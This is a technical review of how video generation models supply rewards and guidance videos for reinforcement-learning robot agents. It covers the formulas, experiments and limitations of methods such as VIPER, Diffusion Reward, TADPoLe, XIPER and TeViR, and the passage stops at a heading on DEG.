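# Video generation models as a source of rewards and guidance for reinforcement learning agents, and how far to trust them

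## Why take rewards from a video model?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. A video generation model produces video frames from an image, a text prompt or earlier frames. Since about 2023, researchers have used video models to supply the reward, or a video of what the agent should be doing, in tasks where a good scoring rule is hard to write by hand. Nearly all of this work concerns robot arms that handle objects, and much of it takes place in simulation.

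### A robot arm and a drawer

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, here a camera image of the arm and the drawer, and chooses an *action*, a motor command such as a small movement of the gripper to the left. The scene changes, and the agent gets a new image and a *reward*, which is a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. One attempt, from the starting position until the drawer is open or time runs out, is an *episode*. The scene then resets for the next attempt, perhaps with the drawer in a slightly different place.

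The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time and not merely the next one. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, give the objective in its standard form:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over the ways an episode can unfold, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The formula doesn't specify where rₜ comes from. In a video game, the score can often serve as the reward, but for a task like opening a drawer, somebody has to decide what deserves a reward and write code that detects it.

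The easiest reward to define is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, a signal that arrives only when the task succeeds. It is hard to misinterpret, but it is close to useless at the start of training, when the arm moves more or less at random. If random motion opens the drawer in one episode out of ten thousand, the agent needs ten thousand attempts, on average, to get its first non-zero reward. Until then, an attempt that nearly hooks the handle scores the same as one that goes nowhere near it. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) reports that in manipulation tasks the agent usually reaches the goal only by chance, so learning is very slow, or never converges if the task is too complex.

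One remedy is an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely seen, but seeking new situations is a poor way to learn to open a drawer. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, with a reward only for the finished task. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited situations never found any reward. The paper's method solved the task by restoring the simulator to earlier states and exploring from there, which can't be done with a physical robot.

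The other remedy is a *dense reward*, a signal at every step or nearly every step. For the drawer, the obvious version rewards the agent for bringing the gripper close to the handle. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail on the drawer task in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which researchers test most of the methods discussed here. The expert-written reward there encourages closeness to the handle, and the gripper may end up pressing against the handle from the outside while the drawer stays shut. To open it, the arm has to lift the gripper, aim for the inner side of the handle and come down behind it. The first part of that movement takes the gripper *away* from the handle and so lowers the reward. The agent is stuck in a local optimum, where every small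 change seems to make things worse.

Liu and colleagues use the case to explain why their own method, DEG, beat the handwritten reward on this task, so they have an interest in the explanation. On most of the 16 tasks in that comparison, the two did about equally well. Handwritten dense rewards can be very good, but Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call writing them laborious and note that it often leads to undesirable outcomes. The extreme form is *reward hacking*, where the agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A handwritten reward in a simulator can also use the exact position of the handle, whereas a physical robot has only its sensors. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that a robot that is supposed to do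 many things needs many rewards, so the work starts again with each new task.

### What a video contains and what it lacks

A recording of an arm opening the drawer properly shows the gripper going up, over and down behind the handle, so nobody has to put that detour into a formula. An *expert video* like this shows the task done well but doesn't record the actions taken. That makes it attractive, because robot data *with* actions is expensive. People usually collect such data by teleoperation, steering the robot by remote control through every motion of the task, over and over, while software logs the joint positions alongside the camera images. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) puts the largest dataset of this kind at roughly one year of recording, and YouTube at about 35,000 years of video.

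Methods that directly copy an expert need to know which motor command the expert gave at each moment. A reward doesn't require those commands because it only has to compare images, and the agent works out its own commands by trial and error. Goldberg is sceptical of internet video as robot data, arguing that nobody can yet recover precise three-dimensional finger and object motion from two-dimensional footage. That seems a stronger objection to extracting motions from video than to taking a reward from it, since an agent can correct small position errors by practising on the real object.

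This video is also less useful than its volume suggests, because most of those 35,000 years show people, in other rooms and from other camera angles. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) notes that internet videos rarely show a particular robot, such as a Franka Emika Panda arm, performing a particular task, such as folding clothes. McCarthy and colleagues call this mismatch *distribution shift*, and add that video contains no information about touch or force, which matters a good deal for a gripper. A laboratory that wants expert videos of its own robot working with a particular drawer therefore has to pay to make them.

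A model trained on a large video collection might help here. It has been trained on a vast number of drawers, hands and handles, and the hope is that it needs only a few clips of the robot in question to learn the rest. Liu and colleagues found that Wan2.1, an open video generation model with 14 billion parameters, could already handle the meaning of scenes and objects without further training, but not the dynamics of the task, such as how a particular robot arm can bend and move. Three to five expert videos per task were enough to adapt it. It is much less clear whether a few clips are enough for scenes messier than a simulated tabletop.

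### How video models work

A video model represents a probability distribution over videos, which are sequences of frames. It assigns high probability to sequences that resemble its training videos and low probability to the rest.

An *autoregressive* model works piece by piece. It looks at the frames so far and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To generate a video, it picks a likely continuation, appends it and repeats. The model of Escontrela and colleagues first compresses each frame into a small grid of codes, 8 by 8 for their simplest images, and then predicts the codes one after another. Because the prediction goes step by step, the log-probability of a whole video is the sum of the log-probabilities of its frames:

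log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model that generates videos can also grade an existing video frame by frame. If a robot's gripper has just hooked a drawer handle, the model assigns a high probability to a next frame in which the drawer is slightly further open, and a low probability to one in which the arm has swung off to the side. The model is weaker at generating video, because each frame builds on the previous ones and small errors accumulate. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025) gives the example of a running person whose legs look lifelike at first and later begin to flail.

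A *diffusion* model processes all the frames together. Training adds random noise to real videos in steps until little else remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss as the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the video, because full-resolution pixels would take too much computation. The results are often photorealistic but slow to produce. The MIT article describes a 50-step process and a hybrid in which a diffusion model trains a faster autoregressive one.

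Without any conditioning, either kind of model would generate an arbitrary plausible video. *Conditioning* means giving the model an input that the video has to fit. A text prompt ("the robot opens the drawer") limits what can happen in the video, and a starting image makes it begin with a particular drawer, position and lighting. For robots, it is useful to combine the two, because each episode may start a little differently and a video of a different drawer would be of limited help.

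*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new examples. Liu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a variant that takes less computation. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a comparatively small set of additional numbers. After fine-tuning on clips of a certain arm, the model assigns higher probability to videos of that arm and lower probability to videos of human hands.

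### Three ways to use one

The most direct use of a video model is to score the agent's behaviour. The agent tries to open the drawer, a camera records it, and a video model trained on expert videos measures how probable or predictable the footage is. This *video-score reward* is high when the agent's behaviour looks like an expert's. Escontrela and colleagues introduced one such method, VIPER, in 2023. They count it as an advantage that the model never has to generate video during the agent's training, since computing a probability is much faster than producing a clip.

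The model can also generate an example for the agent to follow. From the first camera image of an episode and a prompt, it makes a *guidance video*, a clip that shows how the task should go. The agent then earns a *video-matching reward* based on how closely its own camera images resemble the clip. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, first processes both the clip and the agent's images. A common measure of resemblance is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two such lists point in the same direction. DEG uses this approach, as does *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares the agent's recent frames with a goal video from a model called CogVideoX. Generating the video takes the most computation, and Liu and colleagues name its slowness as the main bottleneck of their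 method.

A robot can also take its movements more or less directly from a generated video. According to *CreFlow* (2026), most work on video generation for robot manipulation uses a model to generate a video plan, then converts the plan into commands with an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that led from one frame to the next. Mei and colleagues describe a modular alternative, in which software tracks an object such as a drawer or cup through the generated frames and moves the gripper as if the two were rigidly joined. *CASTER* (2026) starts from generated videos of a person doing the task in the robot's surroundings. Since those videos look plausible but may contain mistakes, the robot gives more weight to the points of the movement that matter for the task instead of trying to match every point. In this use, the video model provides a plan instead of the score it provides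 in the other uses, and there may be no trial-and-error learning.

Two other practices are easy to confuse with using a video model for rewards or plans. The first uses the model as a *simulator*: it receives the agent's action and predicts the next frame, and the agent practises inside these predictions. Errors in a simulator give the agent false beliefs about what its actions do, whereas a faulty reward or plan doesn't change how the environment responds. The boundary is not perfectly clean, because some systems that Mei and colleagues survey, including Dreamer 4, predict both what happens next and the reward for it. The second practice uses rewards to improve the video model itself. *CreFlow* does this to make its generated manipulation videos better guides, so the video model is trained first and the robot later.

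All of these uses share a problem, which is that video models are trained to produce frames that resemble their training videos. Getting the task or the physics right helps only so far as it makes the frames look more likely. Liang and colleagues write that a generator's predictions concern what is probable or feasible, so their survey of robotic reward models excludes video generators unless some component judges whether the task is fulfilled. A guidance video may show the arm opening the wrong drawer or stopping short of the handle (*off-task guidance*), or the right drawer sliding open before the gripper has touched it (*physically implausible guidance*). Yang and colleagues report a similar physical error, a cup that jumps into the robot's hand, and *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) shows a spoon hanging in mid-air and a robot hand passing through a box.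 Standard visual measures typically miss such errors. Human inspection may not be enough either, since human ratings of physical plausibility in *Dream.exe* (2026) had essentially no correlation with task success (r = −0.03). An agent rewarded only for matching a flawed video has no other way to learn that the drawer was supposed to open, unless its designers restore the plain success signal.

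## How can a video model score the agent's own behaviour?

VIPER, the earliest of the video-score rewards described here, gives the agent a higher reward when its footage is more probable under a model trained on expert videos. Later methods also score the agent's own footage, but most measure something other than its probability.

### VIPER's reward

Escontrela and colleagues train an autoregressive model on expert videos and then freeze it, so nothing the agent does can change the grading. The agent acts, the environment returns the next image, and the reward is the log-probability of that image given the recent ones:

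rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ)

The video model uses only the last k images because processing the whole history would take too long. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the resulting reward.

Computing the exact probability of an image would require summing over every combination of compressed codes that could produce it, so the method uses the probability of the frame's own codes as an approximation. The reward is the logarithm of this probability, which is never positive, so the agent tries to keep it as close to zero as possible. With 64 codes at a probability of 0.9 each, the reward is about −6.7, and at 0.5 each it is about −44. The size of the reward therefore depends a good deal on how hard the scene is to predict, which makes it difficult to combine with other rewards.

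The earlier images matter because you can't tell from a single picture of a half-open drawer whether it is opening or closing. Without them, the agent could score well by holding a pose that looks like one frame of an expert video. In the experiments, longer histories helped, though each extension helped less than the one before. A model that predicts many codes of a frame in parallel did much worse than the model that predicts one code at a time, possibly because its probabilities are noisier. The parallel model also took about eight times as long to compute a reward.

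The model also scores parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the task. Escontrela and colleagues noticed this in the video game Pong, where the expert videos never showed the opponent scoring. Once the opponent won a point, the scoreboard showed a number the model had never seen there, and the agent's play became erratic. Masking the scoreboard made the learned behaviour more stable. In the drawer example, a new lamp or a coffee cup left on the table could presumably cause the same problem.

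Most of the expert videos came from other programs. For the simulated bodies of the DeepMind Control Suite and for the Atari games, Escontrela and colleagues trained agents with the true reward, ran 1,000 episodes per task and took their expert videos from the best 50 or 100. For robot-arm tasks, they used a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene. This tests whether videos can replace a reward, but making the videos required a reward or a planner. The researchers list the dependence on expert videos as a limitation.

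Some evidence suggests that a video model can score behaviour it has never seen in exactly that form. One model learned from videos of two robot arms, the first performing 23 tasks and the second 30, with 20 tasks in common. It then provided a usable reward for one arm on a saucepan task that it had only seen the other arm perform.

### Why the most probable video is the wrong target

Maximising log-probability is not quite the same as imitating an expert, because the most probable sequence can differ greatly from a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has roughly 600 heads and 400 tails, but the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which almost never occurs.

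If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the log-probability of 1,000 heads in a row is 1,000 × ln 0.6, or about −511. For any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails, it is 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4, or about −673. The all-heads sequence is more than 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any one of these typical sequences. The coin usually produces a typical sequence only because there are so many of them. An agent that controls the coin and maximises log-probability will produce heads every time, and it will score higher than an agent that imitates the coin perfectly.

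Images have the same problem. A model trained on handwritten digits often assigns its highest probability to an empty background, although no training image is empty. Something similar may happen when video models generate videos. *RLVR-World* (2025) links training on likelihood to repetition in multi-step video prediction, and reports that further training on measures of whole-video quality cut the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. That result concerns generated videos and not rewards, but it fits the suspicion that likelihood favours monotonous video.

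The remedy is to match the expert's whole *distribution* of videos. Let p be the distribution that the video model has learned and q the distribution of videos that the agent produces. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far q is from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(x₁, …, x_T) − ln p(x₁, …, x_T)]

E_q is the average over the agent's own videos. The average of −ln q is the *entropy* of q, written H(q), which measures how varied the agent's videos are. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

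E_q[ln p(x₁, …, x_T)] + H(q)

The first part becomes the sum of the VIPER rewards over time steps, and the second becomes the sum of a reward for variety at each step.

Adding the second part, entropy, corrects the scores in the coin example. An agent that always produces heads gets −0.511 per flip from the first part and 0 from the second. An agent that imitates the coin faithfully gets −0.673 from the first part and +0.673 from the second, for a total of zero, the best possible score.

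The direction of the divergence matters too. Suppose half the expert videos show the drawer being opened from the left and half from the right, and the agent learns only the left. Its divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 for the entire video, which is a mild penalty. The penalty is far larger for footage that experts never produce. The objective therefore allows an agent to master one of the expert's methods and ignore the other, which is probably what most people want from a robot.

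Escontrela and colleagues don't compute the entropy. They put an exploration bonus in its place:

rₜ = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ) + β · bonusₜ

They use two kinds of bonus. In random network distillation (RND), a network is trained to match the outputs of a fixed random network on the images the agent encounters. The bonus is the size of its error, which is large on unfamiliar images. Plan2Explore trains several networks to predict what happens next and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree.

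This substitution is less exact than the derivation suggests. Entropy measures how varied the agent's current behaviour is, whereas both bonuses shrink as the agent gets used to a situation. The derivation gives entropy a weight of 1, but a bonus has its own units, so there is no particular reason to set β = 1, and designers have to find a good value by experiment.

When Escontrela and colleagues set β, the weight on the bonus, to 0, behaviour collapsed on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Performance improved as they raised β towards 1. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) later varied β in XIPER, a descendant of VIPER, on three tasks from the same suite. Removing the bonus improved performance on some tasks but severely reduced it on others, including one where a simulated cheetah has to run. A weight of 1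 gave the most consistent results. So the bonus seems to be a sensible default, but not every task needs it.

### Diffusion Reward: a score for confidence

In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object to log-probability for a different reason. They found that VIPER's rewards fell sharply on expert videos that the model had not seen in training, even though the behaviour was just as good. For example, a robot arm that opens a drawer well from a slightly unusual starting position may score badly because the exact frames are hard to predict.

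Huang and colleagues base their alternative on how much a diffusion model's predictions vary. The model receives two recent frames and generates the next one several times. The generated frames look much alike when the recent frames come from an expert, but differ more when the recent frames come from an arm moving at random. Huang and colleagues measured the differences with LPIPS, a distance between images that is computed from a neural network's features and is 0 for identical images. The average distance was 0.017 after expert footage and 0.060 after random footage.

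Between these extremes, the distance did not always rise with the share of random actions. It was 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, 0.042 at half, and 0.065 at three quarters, which is slightly above the figure for fully random behaviour. The individual measurements also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.017 for expert footage, about as large as the mean. The model had also seen these expert videos during training, so some of its confidence may come from familiarity. The measurements support a rough distinction between expert and poor behaviour, but not a fine scale of quality.

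The reward turns this diversity into a number, the negative entropy of the model's prediction:

−H = E_p[log p(z | c)]

Here c is the recent frames and z is a possible next frame in compressed form. The average is over the frames that the model would generate. The frame that actually comes next doesn't appear in the formula, so the reward depends on the situation the agent has reached, and an action can only affect the rewards that follow it.

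A diffusion model can't report log p(z | c) directly, because a vast number of paths through intermediate noisy images lead to the same frame. The exact probability is a sum over all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore use a *variational bound*, a quantity that they can compute and that never exceeds the true value:

log p(z⁰ | c) ≥ E_q[log (p(z⁰, z¹, …, zᵀ) / q(z¹, …, zᵀ | z⁰, c))]

In this formula, z⁰ is the finished frame, z¹ to zᵀ are increasingly noisy versions of it, and q is now the known process that adds the noise. The fraction compares a path's probability under the model with its probability under the noising process. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. To get a reward, the method generates a frame in 10 steps and evaluates the fraction for the path that led to it. It can repeat this M times and average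 the results. The bound may be tighter in some situations than in others, so comparisons between situations are approximate.

By default, the number of samples, M, is 1. This makes the reward very noisy, so the same two frames can earn different amounts on different occasions. Raising M to 4 cut the speed from about 86 frames per second to 46. The noise seems to be useful. Agents learned worse without randomness in the generation, and they got stuck for a while when M was 4. Huang and colleagues suspect that a noisy reward encourages exploration. If so, part of the benefit comes from something other than a good estimate of the entropy.

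Entropy differs greatly in scale from task to task, because some objects and movements are harder to predict. The method therefore *standardises* the reward. It subtracts the average reward on the expert videos and divides by the standard deviation there. A value of 0 means that the model is as confident as it is on average during expert behaviour, and −2 means two standard deviations less confident. The full reward is

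r = (1 − α) · r_video + α · r_bonus + β · r_success

where r_video is the standardised video term, r_bonus is the RND exploration bonus and r_success is the sparse reward.

Although the method is named after its video model, its default settings (α = 0.95, β = 1) give the video term a weight of only 0.05 and the exploration bonus a weight of 0.95. The two terms have different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each contributes. For example, if the video term is −2 in an unfamiliar position and the bonus is 0.1, their weighted contributions are −0.1 and 0.095, which nearly cancel.

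Tests on two simulated hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, confirm that the small weight matters. Performance was best with α around 0.95. It dropped markedly when α was 1, which removes the video term, and when α was so low that the bonus hardly counted. Huang and colleagues say the video term narrows the space that the bonus would otherwise lead the agent to explore. They set α to 0 for a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, because exploring makes the hand drop the pen.

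Performance also fell dramatically without the sparse reward, though less on the door task, perhaps because an open door is both novel and the goal of the task. VIPER's original experiments used no task reward, so as published it relies more on the video model than this method does.

### Being predicted and being where the model is confident

To compare the two rewards, suppose only three things can happen in the next frame: the drawer slides further open, nothing moves, or the gripper slips off the handle. The table gives invented probabilities for these outcomes, in that order, and the rewards before any standardisation or bonus.

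| Situation | Model's prediction | What happens | Log-probability reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper hooked on the handle | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Drawer opens | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Gripper hooked on the handle | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Gripper slips | −3.00 | −0.39 |
| Unfamiliar position | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Any of the three | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Arm parked beside the drawer | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | Nothing moves | −0.02 | −0.11 |

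The log-probability reward is high when the video model gave a high probability to the frame that came next, so it drops by almost 3 points as soon as the gripper slips. The entropy reward is high when the model's prediction of the next frame has little uncertainty, whatever that frame turns out to be. The slip therefore doesn't lower the entropy reward at that step, and lowers it later only if the following frames make the model's predictions more uncertain. As a result, the two rewards rank a slip from the handle and a moment in an unfamiliar position in opposite orders.

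The log-probability reward and the entropy reward agree on average if events follow the model's probabilities. In the hooked position, the average log-probability is 0.90 × (−0.105) + 0.10 × (−2.996), or −0.394, which is the entropy reward. The two rewards differ when the agent behaves differently from the experts, as a beginner does nearly all the time. A beginner who is in a good position but fumbles gets no immediate penalty from the entropy reward. This could help early in training, and it may also explain why the entropy reward works better on competent but slightly unusual videos.

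Huang and colleagues tested both rewards with an autoregressive and a diffusion model on the door and hammer tasks. The entropy reward and the diffusion model worked better. They were testing their own proposal on only two tasks, but the design separates the choice of reward from the choice of model. However, a reward for confidence can be weakest when the task is nearly done. In two door-opening tasks, the reward dropped in the final stage, and they suggest this is because the door's motion is hard to model.

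The last row of the table shows a problem with both methods, which give the parked arm the best score. Escontrela and colleagues warn that an agent may come to prefer states in which the model has little uncertainty. Some of their robot-arm agents learned to stay almost still until the researchers gave the model fewer frames per second.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, put the objection more generally. A log-probability or an entropy is an absolute score, and it doesn't indicate whether the agent is doing better than a moment ago. Their method, DiTaR, rewards the change in a score:

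rₜ = exp(−eₜ) − exp(−eₜ₋Δ)

DiTaR computes the error eₜ by adding noise to a compressed version of the latest frames and having a network restore it using the earlier frames and a description of the task. The error is the difference between the restored version and the real one, and Δ is a small number of steps. An arm that stays still has the same small error throughout, so the formula gives it zero reward. If the agent enters a predictable situation, it is rewarded only once, for arriving.

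DiTaR also tackles the scoreboard problem. It first trains an encoder to compress clips while a text description of the task is available, so storing what the text already covers brings little benefit. It then removes the text from the part of the system that reconstructs the video and trains a second encoder to supply the missing information from the video alone. Only the second encoder's output enters the reward. When Li and colleagues compared DiTaR with earlier methods, VIPER and Diffusion Reward both performed worse than a sparse reward with an exploration bonus and no video term. Li and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own method, but the result still counts against the earlier two.

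### TADPoLe: a text prompt instead of expert videos

All the rewards so far need videos of experts. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces TADPoLe, a method designed to work without them. It uses Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image diffusion model, to measure how well each image of the agent fits a prompt such as "opening a drawer". The model stays frozen and is never trained on the robot.

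For each new image o, the method adds random noise ε. The diffusion model then predicts that noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The reward has two ingredients:

r_align = ‖ε̂(o, text) − ε̂(o)‖²

r_rec = ‖ε̂(o) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(o, text) − ε‖²

The first ingredient is the squared difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. A large difference counts as good. Luo and colleagues reason that without a prompt, the model only moves the noisy image towards the nearest clean one, while a prompt that matches something in the image makes the model also bring out what the prompt describes. If the prompt has nothing to do with the image, it changes the prediction little and the difference stays small. The second ingredient measures how much the prompt improves the prediction of the noise that the method added. It is positive if the prompt helps the model recover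 the original image, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the image looks natural.

They present the first argument as a hypothesis, and one of their own illustrations casts doubt on it. When they gave the model images of a simulated dog that had fallen over, with the prompt "a dog walking", its output moved towards an upright dog. A strong pull like that could raise the first term even for a bad image. The second term should then fall, because the upright dog is a poor reconstruction of the fallen one. It isn't clear how often this happens in training, because the illustration shows many denoising steps and the reward uses only one.

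The amount of noise has to be moderate. With very little noise, the model recovers the image with or without the prompt. With a lot, it can barely detect the image and fills in generic structure either way. In both cases, the two predictions are similar, so the reward can't separate good images from bad ones. TADPoLe draws the noise level from the range 400 to 500 on the model's scale, where 1,000 is close to pure noise.

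The final reward is

r = symlog(2000 · r_align) + symlog(200 · r_rec)

where symlog(x) is ln(1 + |x|) with the sign of x, a function that compresses large values. These constants aren't innocent details. Luo and colleagues chose them by how well a simulated human figure stood and walked according to the true reward. With the two weights swapped, the walking score fell from 226 to 2.7, and without symlog it fell to 4.6. The same constants then worked reasonably well elsewhere. TADPoLe needs no expert videos, then, but its settings did need a task where somebody could measure success.

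A single image can't show speed, and often can't show direction. The walking scores come from *Video-TADPoLe*, which replaces the image model with AnimateDiff, a text-to-video model. It scores overlapping windows of up to eight consecutive frames, and the reward for an action is the average over all the windows that contain its frame. The video model needs a higher noise level than the image model, between 500 and 600, because it can reconstruct a frame from clearer patches in neighbouring frames.

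This reward doesn't use expert behaviour as a reference, so the prompt alone specifies what the agent should do. Luo and colleagues note that they can't control how much each word affects the reward. With some prompts, the agent may stand still because it already matches the noun ("a dog"). For the Meta-World tasks, they added the sparse success signal to this reward. Averaged over all twelve tasks, the combination did worse than the sparse signal alone, although it solved one task that the sparse signal alone never did.

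A general video model may also know too little about a particular simulated arm. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, tried several ways to close that gap for Video-TADPoLe. The most successful on Meta-World leaves the large model untouched and trains a small one, less than a tenth of its size, on 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks. At every reward computation, the method mixes their noise predictions:

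ε̃ = ε_large(x) + a · (ε_large(x, text) + g · ε_small(x, text) − ε_large(x))

The constants a and g set the influence of the prompt and of the small model. The large model has the main influence, and the small one adds what it has learned about this arm on this table. Although seven of the nine test tasks were absent from the adaptation videos, agents succeeded far more often with the adapted model than with the unadapted one. The method therefore needs expert videos again, but they can show tasks other than the one the agent is learning. Luo, Zeng and colleagues also note that a model can usefully score the robot's frames even if it can't generate a convincing video of the robot.

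### XIPER: translate the image, then score it

A lab may have good expert videos that look wrong, for example because they come from a simulator while the agent is a physical robot. VIPER would give low scores to the robot's footage however well it moved. XIPER, the method of Yang, Zu and colleagues, first translates each camera image into the visual style of the expert videos and then applies VIPER's reward to the translated images:

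rₜ = ln p(T(oₜ) | T(oₜ₋ₖ), …, T(oₜ₋₁)) + β · bonusₜ

T is the translation network, the o's are the agent's own camera images, and k is 16. Both T and the video model stay frozen while the agent learns.

Training T is the hard part because no paired images show the same moment in both styles. XIPER uses neural optimal transport. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish translated images from real ones in the expert's style, and T learns to produce images that the critic can't distinguish from real ones. A penalty on the change from input to output discourages T from producing unrelated images in the right style. T trains on images of random movements in both settings, which are easy to record, and XIPER needs expert videos only from the expert's setting. The experiments used 50 episodes of each kind per task.

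In one set of tests, the expert bodies were orange and the agent's body was grey. In another, the agent had a thicker body, which also changes how it moves. VIPER without translation worked fairly well despite the change of colour but failed with the change of shape. XIPER did better than the competing methods on most of these tasks.

The translation adds error, because the video model now scores a generated image instead of a camera image. If T draws a balancing pole a few degrees too upright, the video model scores the pole at the wrong angle. Yang, Zu and colleagues tested this with translation networks of different quality. Poor ones ruined learning on all three tasks. Mediocre ones were good enough for some running and walking, where they occasionally matched the best network, but with them learning failed completely on pole balancing. Opening a drawer by its handle is probably more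 like pole balancing than running, because an error of a centimetre can make the gripper miss the handle.

On a physical robot, only the reward itself has been tested, and no agent has yet trained on it. XIPER, using expert videos only from a simulator, scored recordings of a real arm reaching for a target, and its scores rose and fell roughly with the true reward. The translation also removed cables and other hardware that the simulator doesn't show.

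## How is a generated video turned into a reward?

The designer of a video-matching reward has to decide how to measure the similarity between the agent's camera images and the generated clip, and which frame of the clip to compare each image with. Choosing the frame is hard because the agent rarely moves at the same pace as the clip. Suppose the arm in the clip reaches the drawer handle after 60 frames, but the agent needs 90 steps. Comparing each step with the frame of the same number would lower the agent's reward from step 61 onward, however well the agent handled the drawer.

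### TeViR: eight frames and a limit that moves forward

*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-to-video diffusion model the first image of an episode and a short instruction such as "Open a drawer." The model produces eight frames, from frame 0, the starting image, to frame 7, which should show the finished task. Each frame combines three camera views, from the left of the arm, from above and from close to the gripper. An encoder compresses the three images separately, and the method stacks the results so that the video model generates all the views together and keeps them consistent.

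The similarity between the agent's current images and generated frame h is a weighted average over the cameras:

σ(zₜ, ẑₕ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(zₜⁱ, ẑₕⁱ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here zₜⁱ is the compressed image from camera i at step t, ẑₕⁱ is its generated counterpart, cos is the cosine similarity and wᵢ is the camera's weight. For opening a drawer, the weights are 0.5 for the left camera, 0.2 for the top and 0.7 for the close one. Suppose the gripper rests in front of the handle when it should be behind it. The mistake is barely visible from the left and top, where the similarities are 0.90 and 0.95, but the similarity for the close camera is 0.60 (these three figures are invented). The average is 0.82 with equal weights and 0.76 with the drawer weights. The threshold for a match on this task is 0.8, so the faulty position would count as a match with equal weights but not with the drawer weights. For closing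 a window, which takes a sideways movement, the top camera has a weight of 0.8 and the other two have 0.2 each.

To deal with the schedule, TeViR keeps a number M that limits the comparison to the first M frames. Among these, it finds the frame h* that is most similar to the agent's current images, and computes two rewards:

r_dist = σ(zₜ, ẑₕ*)

r_prog = 0.125 · h* + 1{σ(zₜ, ẑ₇) > θ}

The *distance reward*, r_dist, is the similarity itself. The *progress reward*, r_prog, increases with the number of the matched frame. Its last term is 1 if the similarity between the agent's images and the final frame exceeds the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. M increases by one whenever the similarity to the newest permitted frame, number M − 1, reaches θ.

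Suppose M is 5, so that frames 0 to 4 are available, and the agent's images match frame 4 with a similarity of 0.85. The agent receives 0.85 + 0.125 × 4 = 1.35. Because 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.8, M rises to 6 and frame 5 becomes available at the next step. An equally good match with frame 5 would pay about 1.48. An agent that stays at frame 4 goes on collecting 1.35 per step, so it gains by moving on, but only a little. (The published procedure sets M to 0 at the start, which leaves no frame to compare with at the first step. Starting at 1 avoids the problem.)

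Chen and colleagues introduced the limit because an agent might otherwise skip a necessary stage, for example by pulling at a door before grasping the knob. With the limit, resembling frame 6 doesn't count until the agent has matched the frames before it. The formula puts no such condition on the bonus for the final frame, so the agent can earn it by any route.

The full reward adds an RND exploration bonus. If the environment provides a success signal, a variant called TeViR+ uses it in place of the final-frame bonus. Chen and colleagues removed the components one at a time on two tasks. Without the progress reward, learning often failed, and without the exploration bonus, it was slow and ended in poor performance. The close camera on its own gave too little guidance, but leaving it out made training unstable where the arm had to handle an object carefully. They also scored three attempts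 by a physical arm to open a drawer. The rewards distinguished the successful attempt from one where the arm barely moved and another where it failed to grasp the handle. Three recordings are a very small test, though they include a failure that came fairly close to success.

Chen and colleagues call TeViR's video model pre-trained, but they describe training it on expert videos of the robot, 30 per view for each task. Only the part that processes the instruction comes from a general model, and they leave training on internet-scale video to future work. TeViR is therefore good evidence about matching a generated video, but weaker evidence about using general knowledge from a large video model.

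### DEG: an encoder that can tell neighbouring frames apart

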